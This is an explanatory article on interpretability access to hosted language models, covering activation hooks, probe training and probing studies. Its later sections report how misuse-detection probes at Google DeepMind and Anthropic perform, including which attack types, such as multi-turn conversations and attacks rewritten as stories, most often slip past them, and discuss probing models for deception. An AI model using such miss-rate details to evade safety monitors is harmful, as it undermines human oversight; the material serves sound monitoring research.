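# Access to model internals for interpretability research: what an API with activation hooks could support

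## Weights, activations and the levels of access to a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this means examining the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and working out which ones carry which information and which ones change the answer. A researcher who has the model's files can do this on a suitable machine, but hardly anyone outside the developer has the files for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep them on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes text from a customer's program and returns text.

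*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a field split by access to models, with laboratories studying their own models in private and academic groups studying small open models in the hope that the findings generalise. An activation API might narrow the gap by letting outsiders read or change the numbers inside a hosted model without receiving the files that define it. How much research it could support depends on what those numbers are and how much access outsiders already have.

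### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. The model first splits a prompt into tokens, the pieces in which it handles all text. Short, common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into several. The prompt "The kettle is on the" might become six tokens, with "kettle" split into "ket" and "tle".

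The model then swaps each token for a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which it looks up in a table learned during training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps for every token. Each layer adds to the sum twice. Its attention step lets each position gather information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the final "the" can come to reflect the fact that the sentence concerns a kettle. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. If h(l) is the stream after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of that layer's attention step and MLP, then

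h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

and, after the last layer L,

h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)].

A layer can only add to the residual stream, though it can cancel something already there by adding its negative. This makes the stream convenient to work with, because a researcher who reads it halfway up the stack gets the accumulated result of every layer below, and one who adds a vector to it does the same thing a layer does.

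After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final token to a standard size, which gives a vector z. It compares z with a learned vector u(t) for each token t in its vocabulary, and the dot product is that token's raw score, or logit:

logit(t) = z · u(t).

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(t) = exp(z · u(t)) / Σ exp(z · u(i)), summing over every token i in the vocabulary.

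The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and starts again. If "stove" has a logit of 9 and "table" a logit of 7, "stove" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "table". The other tokens' scores don't affect this ratio, because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels.

Chlenski and colleagues build on that cancellation. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals z · (u(stove) − u(table)), which is the position of z along one direction. A customer who receives log-probabilities therefore learns a little about the inside of the model. Five log-probabilities give four independent numbers about a vector with thousands of entries. All four describe the last layer after the rescaling, and the customer can't observe the earlier layers.

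### Weights, activations and outputs

Training sets the weights, which consist of the table of starting vectors, the matrices inside each attention step and MLP, and the vectors u(t). After training, the weights stay the same for every user and prompt. Anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model.

The activations are all the intermediate values the model computes between a prompt and its answer, including h, a, m and z. They are computed anew for each input, and their number grows with the length of the text. A model with 80 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers produces 320 million residual-stream values for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 640 million for a prompt of 2,000, while its weights stay the same. The outputs are the logits, the probabilities and the generated text.

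The common phrase "attention weights" can blur the distinction between weights and activations. Some papers use it for the attention pattern, the grid of numbers that records how strongly each token draws on each of the others. That grid depends on the input, so it is an activation. The weights are the fixed matrices the model uses to compute it.

### What a hook does

A hook is a small function that a researcher attaches to a named point in the model. When the computation arrives at that point, the software passes the current activation to the function and carries on with whatever the function returns. In pseudocode, one hook that reads and one that writes look like this:

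```
saved = {}

def read(h):              # h: residual stream after layer 20, one row per token
    saved["layer 20"] = copy(h)
    return h              # unchanged

def write(h):             # h: residual stream after layer 30
    return h + 4 * v      # v: a chosen vector, as long as one row of h

model.run("The kettle is on the",
          hooks = {"layer 20 output": read,
                   "layer 30 output": write})
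```

At layer 20, the first hook stores a copy of the stream without changing the run. After layer 30, the second hook adds four times v to every token's vector. All later layers compute from the altered sum, which changes the final logits. Researchers call this steering. If the second hook instead returned a stream saved from a different prompt, the experiment would be activation patching. If it returned zeros or an average value, it would be an ablation, which tests what the model does without that component. The hooks don't change the weights, so the next run without them gives the ordinary result.

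Neither function refers to a weight. Both must run on the machine that holds the weights, but the person who wrote them need not have access to that machine or even see the activations. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 white paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher could train a probe (a small classifier that predicts some property from activations) without viewing the values it trains on. An ablation can also be informative when nobody knows the removed values. A company that hosts hooks could therefore let users compute on activations and return only the results.

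### Black box, grey box, white box

Researchers describe levels of access to a system with terms from security and software testing, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted to AI models. With black-box access, a user can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as input embeddings, the activations of inner neurons, or sampling probabilities. White-box access gives the user full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change to any number inside the model would change a chosen score), and lets the user fine-tune the model (train it further).

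Casper and colleagues coined the term "de facto white-box access" for access that lets a user run arbitrary processes on a model indirectly, with the single constraint that the user cannot copy its parameters. They class it as a very light shade of grey-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers documentation, source code, training data and the results of a developer's internal tests.

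They then list auditing techniques and mark the level of access each one needs. Test sets and hand-written attacks work at every level from black-box upwards, while attacks that use sampling probabilities need grey-box access. Gradient-based attacks, attacks on the model's internal representations, mechanistic interpretability and fine-tuning need at least de facto white-box access. Only copying the parameters requires full white-box access, so on this account an auditor could use every listed auditing method without holding the weights. The list is based on the judgement of 21 researchers, not on a trial of de facto white-box access, and they call the design of an API with the necessary breadth, flexibility and security an open research problem.

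The grey-box column is harder to interpret because Casper and colleagues mark mechanistic interpretability as impossible with grey-box access, yet include neuron activations in their definition of that access. They use sampling probabilities, the most familiar kind of grey-box access, to represent the whole category. An API that returned only activations would fit the definition and allow much of the work that the column marks as impossible. The level of access an activation API gives therefore depends on the hooks it accepts. A service that only reads out a few layers is clearly grey-box, while one that accepts arbitrary reads and writes, computes gradients and permits fine-tuning gives de facto white-box access.

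The same paper gives an example of how access to activations can help. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the model's answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but finding no slant in those answers does not rule out a slant on other questions. With access to activations, the auditor can test whether a classifier can tell the two groups apart from the model's internal representations. If it cannot, Casper and colleagues argue, this is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

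If a model's activations carried no information about a user's politics, its answers could not depend on that information, but a model that has just processed the words "as a conservative" will almost certainly carry it somewhere. The presence of the information does not show that the answers depend on it. If a classifier fails to find the information, a better one might have succeeded. To find out whether the information matters, the auditor has to change it inside the model and see whether the answers change too, which requires a hook that can write to the activations.

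Papers define these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adopts the three main levels but counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for the position of a company that deploys another firm's model and has the prompts, server logs and records of tool use, but no model internals. A regulator who demanded "grey-box access" could therefore get activations under one definition and log files under the other.

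### Access as a set of permissions

Bucknall and Trager sort access to transformer models into five categories instead of placing it on a scale. They define each category as a set of specific permissions, and they checked which of these the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered on 10 August 2023.

| Category | Permissions it contains | On offer in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts automatically; seeing logits or probabilities; choosing the sampling method | Prompts and some sampling settings from all three; log-probabilities from OpenAI only, for up to five tokens |
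| Fine-tuning | Supervised training; training with a custom objective; reinforcement learning | Supervised training from OpenAI only, on base GPT-3 models |
| Inspecting | Viewing weights, activations and attention, gradients, or embeddings and the residual stream; running custom functions on any of these | Nothing |
| Modifying | Changing weights, activations and attention, or embeddings and the residual stream; running custom functions that alter values in place | Nothing |
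| Meta-information | Training data; snapshots from different stages of training; families of related models; details of architecture and training | Model families from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The hooks in the pseudocode are the "custom functions" in the inspecting and modifying rows. Those rows list weights and activations separately, so a provider can grant access to one without the other. The scale from black to white hides this option because it suggests that a higher level always means more access of every kind.

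Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" with fuller information about models, output logits, stable versions, flexible fine-tuning and access to model families. They left out any inspection or modification of model internals because of "their sensitivity and the nascency of methods that make use of them". They were judging the situation in 2023. Internals are still sensitive, but interpretability methods have had three more years to develop.

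### What closed models expose in late 2026

Commercial APIs have not come closer to exposing model internals since then. Chlenski and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the APIs of most widely deployed language models expose log-probabilities at best. Developers who use OpenAI's main interface can request extra data with a response, including web-search sources, log-probabilities and an encrypted version of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI does not list activations as an option.

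Even log-probabilities have become harder to get from the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the wider GPT-6 family, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says that developers can request log-probabilities only when reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" setting, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, does not mention log-probabilities.

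Anthropic's API gave no log-probabilities in August 2023, and Chlenski and colleagues found the same for the Claude models in 2026. Because Claude and GPT-5 did not return log-probabilities, they had to leave both out of their comparison of open and closed models. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. Google may since have stopped providing them for its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, one customer reports that in their own test Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none through either of the company's APIs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

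An activation API would add to these services the parts of the inspecting and modifying rows that concern activations, but not the parts that concern weights. Some published research depends on the weights. As examples of work that inspects parameters, Bucknall and Trager cite studies that visualise weights and one that breaks weight matrices down into simpler components. Other methods use weights only incidentally. The logit lens, for instance, takes the residual stream at an early layer, rescales it and compares it with the vectors u(t), to see which token the model would favour if the remaining layers did not exist. Those vectors are weights, but the server could do the multiplication and return only the scores. A method that seems to require the whole model may therefore need only controlled access to the activations, so each method has to be checked separately.

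## How a probe is trained, and how much data that takes

Probing is convenient to check first because it only reads activations. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, and collects texts with and without it. The model processes each text while a hook saves some of its activations. The researcher trains a probe to tell the two groups apart using only those activations. If the probe also correctly sorts texts it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property.

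### Choosing the texts and the place to read

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They wrote their statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and kept them simple enough that the labels very likely matched what the models represented as true. This matters because the researcher wants to find what the model represents as true, which can differ from what is true in the world. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, took the same precaution with spam emails. They asked the model whether each email was spam, compared its logits for "Yes" and "No", and discarded the emails where the model's answer differed from the label.

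A text of 1,000 tokens produces 60,000 residual-stream vectors in a model with 60 layers, and most probes read only a few of them. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose which vectors to read. They gave the model a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and a true one with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied the residual stream from the true run into the false run, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The output shifted when they patched the city's name, the end of the statement and its punctuation mark, or the last token of the input. They trained their probes on the vectors at the punctuation mark, using layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

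Patching requires a hook that can write, but a researcher with only read access can train a probe at every layer and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects a layer this way. Developers with full access sometimes skip the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained on a layer from the middle of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations of all layers into one long vector for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and their probe got worse as they removed layers.

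### From many vectors to one score

A label usually belongs to a whole text, but the model computes a vector for every token. Pooling is the rule that reduces many vectors to one score. Some probes read only the last token. Others score every token and take the average:

f = (1/n) Σ w · x(j), summing over the n tokens,

where x(j) is the activation at token j and w is the probe's direction, a vector of the same length. An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh more heavily:

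f = Σ a(j) (v · x(j)), with a(j) = exp(q · x(j)) / Σ exp(q · x(i)).

Training adjusts the vector q, which determines where the probe looks, together with v, which determines what it reads there.

The pooling rule affects what kind of mistake a probe makes. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from one harmful paragraph in a long document, and the averaging linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. Taking the maximum over tokens avoids the dilution, but a single odd token can then cause a false positive. Cunningham and colleagues compromised by averaging the scores over windows of 16 tokens during training, so that only a consistent run of suspicious tokens counts.

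### Fitting the direction

The simplest probe needs no optimisation. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the texts with the property and μ⁻ the average of those without it. The difference-of-means probe uses

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with score s(x) = θ · x,

and predicts that the property is present when the score exceeds the midpoint θ · (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) follows this recipe with last-token activations from 5,000 texts per class.

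A logistic probe instead estimates a probability:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here y is the label, 1 or 0. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss,

−Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)],

usually with a penalty on the size of w. The loss has no closed-form solution, so an optimiser approaches the minimum in many small steps.

The two methods can give different directions for the same data. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), by +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while an unrelated feature moves it along (0.6, 0.8) by random amounts between −2 and 2. The unrelated feature averages out within each class, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along truth. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the unrelated feature's direction and so unaffected by it.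 This direction separates the two classes perfectly, but it is 37 degrees from the truth direction.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction from which a concept is easiest to read a filter, and calls the direction in which activations move with the concept a pattern. A good filter is what an alarm needs, but a researcher who wants to steer the model or make a claim about how it works needs the pattern. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic ones, but that changing activations along the difference-of-means direction affected the model's answers more than changing them along the logistic direction. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports the same advantage for difference-of-means over logistic regression, using interventions that reflected activations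 across the plane perpendicular to the probe's direction.

### Scoring on held-out and shifted data

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The positive scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

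The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor runs at one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives the probe catches when its threshold wrongly flags, for example, 1% of negatives. Even 1% can be too many. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, then among a million messages such a monitor flags about 10,000 harmless ones to catch at most 100 attacks. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

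Scores on held-out texts from the same source as the training data can overstate how well a probe works. Marks and Tegmark report that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe trained on sentences about cities can learn to detect that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which indicates truth only in sentences without a negation. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained on statements together with their negations and tested on other topics. Kramár and colleagues used test sets that all differed from the training and validation data. For instance, their harmless validation prompts contained no coding requests, and the matching test prompts contained only coding requests. They chose the probe's threshold using the validation data, before looking at the test results.

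### How many examples a probe needs

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on between 10 and 590 conversations written by language models. The probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open-weight Google model, to detect whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the high-stakes and harm probes, but by up to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

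Most of the gap comes from differences in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on other kinds. Within a single kind, about 7 to 11 generated examples gave half the possible improvement for every property tested. A high-stakes probe trained on one kind reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, while an instruction probe reached only 0.80. A reply can ignore an instruction by refusing it, contradicting a document the user supplied or answering an earlier question, and training on examples of one failure does little to help the probe detect the others. Checkervarty tested only three properties, so these numbers are a rough guide for other properties.

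Sometimes positive examples are scarce because the behaviour is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails, adding either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750. The extra ordinary emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average, but the advantage disappeared with 50 to 150 spam emails. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as they point out, and ten examples may not be enough for a subtler one. Other studies used larger training sets. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 prompts, and Cunningham and colleagues found that training on about a quarter of their data worked as well as training on more.

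### What a high score is evidence of

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to predict each word's part of speech. Then, as a control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. These follow no linguistic rule, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real task is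 much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it predicted random tags nearly as well.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on a control task for a probe that other tests had shown to be the most selective of those compared. It questions the assumption that the answers to a random task can come only from the probe. Activations also carry each word's identity, which is needed to look up its random tag. Control tasks are still used, with designs that fit the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control,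 by a mean of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for the birth years of 8,000 people on Llama-2-7B, using ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights. To test a probe's direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along it with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. The least-squares probe had the lower prediction error, 0.07 against 0.25 for the ridge probe. But swapping along the least-squares direction left an error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as with no swap, while swapping along the ridge direction cut the error to 7.1.

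The formula for the probe's weight explains the failure. Along any principal direction of the activations (one of the uncorrelated axes into which their variation can be split), the weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where var is the variance of the activations along the direction, cov is their covariance with the label, and n is the number of examples. A direction unrelated to the label still has a small covariance by chance, of typical size (σ × σ_y)/√n, where σ and σ_y are the standard deviations of the activations along it and of the label. With λ = 0 the weight is therefore about σ_y/(σ√n), which grows as the direction gets quieter. For 8,000 examples and σ_y = 1, an irrelevant direction with σ = 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with σ = 0.01 gets about 1.1. The quiet directions dominate the probe, and the model ignores them. The penalty puts a floor under the denominator.

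Emneby and colleagues scored the birth-year probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to, so overfitting accounts for some of the low prediction error. It can't account for all of it, because the same thing happened in a toy transformer for which they could list every possible input. They recommend choosing λ by how well interventions work, which again requires a hook that can write to activations. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found a similar pattern when removing directions associated with a model giving way on its answer. Removing directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 made no difference, though even the lower score was well above chance. Removing one whose probe scored 0.778 cut the model's changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold, but they show that a statistically significant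 probe may have found something the model doesn't act on.

### The volume of activations

Take a large model whose residual stream has 10,000 dimensions, with each number stored in two bytes. One activation takes up 20 kilobytes, and the totals grow quickly:

- A million activations at one layer: 1,000,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 20 GB.
- The same million at each of 60 layers, to find the best one: 1.2 TB.
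- 500 million activations at one layer: 10 TB. Researchers commonly train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, on at least this many.

Few probing studies have a million labelled texts, but they can reach these volumes because each token has its own activation. Checkervarty capped conversations at 1,024 tokens, so 590 of them contain up to 604,000 activations, or 12 GB at the dimensions assumed here. If the server averaged each conversation into one vector before saving it, the total would be 12 MB. The harmless long prompts that Kramár and colleagues used for testing averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so one would fill about 18 GB at a single layer. Training directly on long prompts cost them 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

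Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 20 GB takes under three minutes to download, 1.2 TB takes 2.7 hours and 10 TB takes 22 hours. A university group could tolerate any of these times. The bigger problem is that once users have all the activations, the provider can no longer control what anyone does with them. Someone could use them to work out facts about the model that the provider wanted to keep private.

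### Fitting the probe on the server

The finished probe consists of a direction of 10,000 numbers and a threshold. At four bytes per number, it takes up about 40 kilobytes, 1/500,000 of the 20 GB used to train it. A provider could run the model, fit the probe alongside it and return only the probe. The server's workload depends on the kind of probe.

To train a difference-of-means probe, the server keeps a running sum and a count of the activations in each class. It discards each activation after adding it. Dividing the sums by the counts gives the class means, μ⁺ and μ⁻, which determine the probe's direction and midpoint threshold. The server never stores more than 80 kilobytes, however many texts the study uses.

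Least squares needs more, but still a fixed amount. Put the activations in the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, after subtracting the means from both. Ridge regression minimises ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (G + λI)⁻¹ h, with G = XᵀX = Σ x(i) x(i)ᵀ and h = Xᵀy = Σ y(i) x(i),

where I is the identity matrix. The data enter only through G, the second-moment matrix, and h. Both are sums over examples, so the server can add up one batch at a time and discard each batch afterwards. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression*, proves the corresponding result for data scattered across many clients: adding up their separate matrices gives exactly the solution that pooling all the raw data would have given.

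With 10,000 dimensions, G has 100 million entries and takes 400 MB at four bytes each, as much as 20,000 raw activations. In a small study, the matrix is therefore larger than the data it summarises, and using it makes sense only if it stays on the server. Once the server has G, training more probes takes little extra computation. Trying another λ means solving the same equations again with the new value. A control task with shuffled labels changes h but not G, so the server needs only one extra 40 KB vector per control, which it can compute while it reads the activations. G and the class means also give the covariance that Marks and Tegmark use to correct the difference-of-means probe when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

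Logistic regression has no such summary. Each training step moves w against the gradient of the loss,

Σ [σ(w · x(i) + b) − y(i)] x(i).

The bracket is the current error on example i. It changes whenever w changes, and because of the sigmoid, it can't be separated into a part that depends on w and a part that depends on the data. The server therefore has to go through the activations again at every step. Kramár and colleagues use 1,000 steps, each over the whole training set. An attention probe's token weights also change as q changes, so the server can't average the token activations beforehand and must keep them all.

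| Probe | What the server keeps, at one layer | Passes over the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Two class sums: 80 KB | One |
| Least squares, or difference of means with covariance correction | Second-moment matrix and class sums: about 400 MB | One |
| Logistic, on averaged tokens | One vector per text: 20 KB each | One per training step |
| Attention | One vector per token: 20 KB each | One per training step |

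Running the training loop on the server is ordinary engineering, but it requires storage and a decision about how long to keep the activations. Kramár and colleagues save them to disk, which makes repeated experiments on a single layer much faster. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing them during training, and Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers, since each one adds to the storage needed. The user could also run the loop outside the server, sending w and receiving the gradient at each step. A thousand steps would transfer only 80 MB, but the server would still have to store or recompute the activations.

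### What the user gives up

Bucknall and Trager suggest that training a probe may not require seeing the activations, and the arithmetic supports this. For the difference of means and least squares, even the server does not need to keep them. One researcher they interviewed thought that some representations were understood well enough to probe without knowing the underlying numbers. Another objected that any such interface would reveal much about the model's architecture, including the sizes of its components. A returned probe does reveal the width of the residual stream, which equals the probe's length.

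Users could still do part of the error analysis. They have their own texts, and if a server returned a score for every token, which takes 4 MB for a million tokens, they could find the worst mistakes and read them. Finding out why the probe made them is harder. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations along their two directions of greatest variance and saw that, in a small model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". They also saw that when they used activations from the last word of a statement, instead of the punctuation mark after it, statements sometimes clustered by that word, such as those ending in "China", whether or not they were true. A server could return such plots, but the researcher has to know which one to ask for.

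Mislabelled texts are easier to find when the researcher has the activations, because their activations tend to lie near those of texts with the other label, and the researcher can look up each text's nearest neighbours. Scores alone show only which texts the probe got wrong, and those include difficult texts as well as mislabelled ones. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of their probes' failures.

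A server with a fixed menu of training methods most limits research on new pooling rules and training recipes, because it can run only what its builders thought to include. Kramár and colleagues tried many ways of combining tokens, and searched for more with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better ones. Training settings also affect the results. On a set of public classification tasks, their linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while an earlier group's logistic regression had reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. A researcher who received only the finished probe might conclude that the model represents the property poorly, whereas one with the raw activations could refit the probe under other settings and see whether the score improves.

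## What probing studies of large models needed and found

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have trained probes on their own commercial models to use as safeguards against misuse. Most outside groups have worked on open-weight models, often on questions with less certain labels, such as whether a model is lying or has noticed that someone is testing it.

### Catching misuse in commercial models

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at every token of the prompt. Of the 3,175 training prompts, 1,928 were short attacks that security experts had selected and labelled, 1,206 were harmless, and 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Some of the harmless prompts came from real users, with personal information removed.

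As a baseline, they asked three Gemini models to classify the same prompts. They ranked all the classifiers by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%. The probe they selected, which averages token scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, scored 2.64%. A plain linear probe scored 6.18%.

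This ranking depends on the weights, and so on how many attacks the developer is willing to miss to avoid refusing a harmless request. An earlier version of the analysis counted a false alarm 50 times as much as a miss. With those weights, the selected type of probe did better than both language models, scoring 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues abandoned these weights because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through.

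The two approaches also miss different attacks:

| Type of attack | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations of several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks that another model had rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

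The probe did worst on the rewritten attacks, which were not in its training data, and on conversations, for which it had only 41 harmful training examples. A prompted language model needs no training examples and did better on both, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues combined the two, using the probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to Flash. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. A cheaper setting, which cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt, still had a lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and most overlap.

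Cunningham and colleagues built a similar combination at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 at every token of the prompt and reply. They trained it on labels from a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the system had tried to extract weapons information. They compared it with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of that size.

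With every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the one based on Haiku, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe may detect something that a separate text classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights of the average on the test data, which would normally inflate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

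The production version used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent an exchange to the Haiku classifier only when the probe's score passed a threshold. It ran on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a text classifier that reads every exchange.

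Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Attackers on an earlier system without probes found five in 569,000. At that earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would turn up nearly half the time by chance. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that the probe made the system cheaper to run than that it made the system safer.

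Commercial products now use probes of this kind. Google drew on results from Kramár and colleagues for the misuse probes it has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) treats such probes as a new kind of extension to the software that serves language models, with different probes switched on for different requests. Developers thus already run read-only hooks on live traffic for their own purposes.

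### Deception and awareness of being tested

Labeling a training set is harder for deception than for cyberattacks, because the label depends on what the model represents as true as well as on what it writes. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues trained linear probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than guessing on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but they were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion parameters and more than 90% accurate on versions trained to reason step by step.

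A deceptive argument may also read differently from an honest one, so these accuracies alone don't show that the activations provide information beyond the text. Testing that would require the comparison Kramár and colleagues made, against a model that reads the same words. The trend with size still matters for access, because a researcher limited to the smallest models would have concluded that probes can't detect deception.

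Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carry the signal. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the saved activations, and repeated the process on what remained. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Blocking a single direction inside the model would probably leave most of the signal in place.

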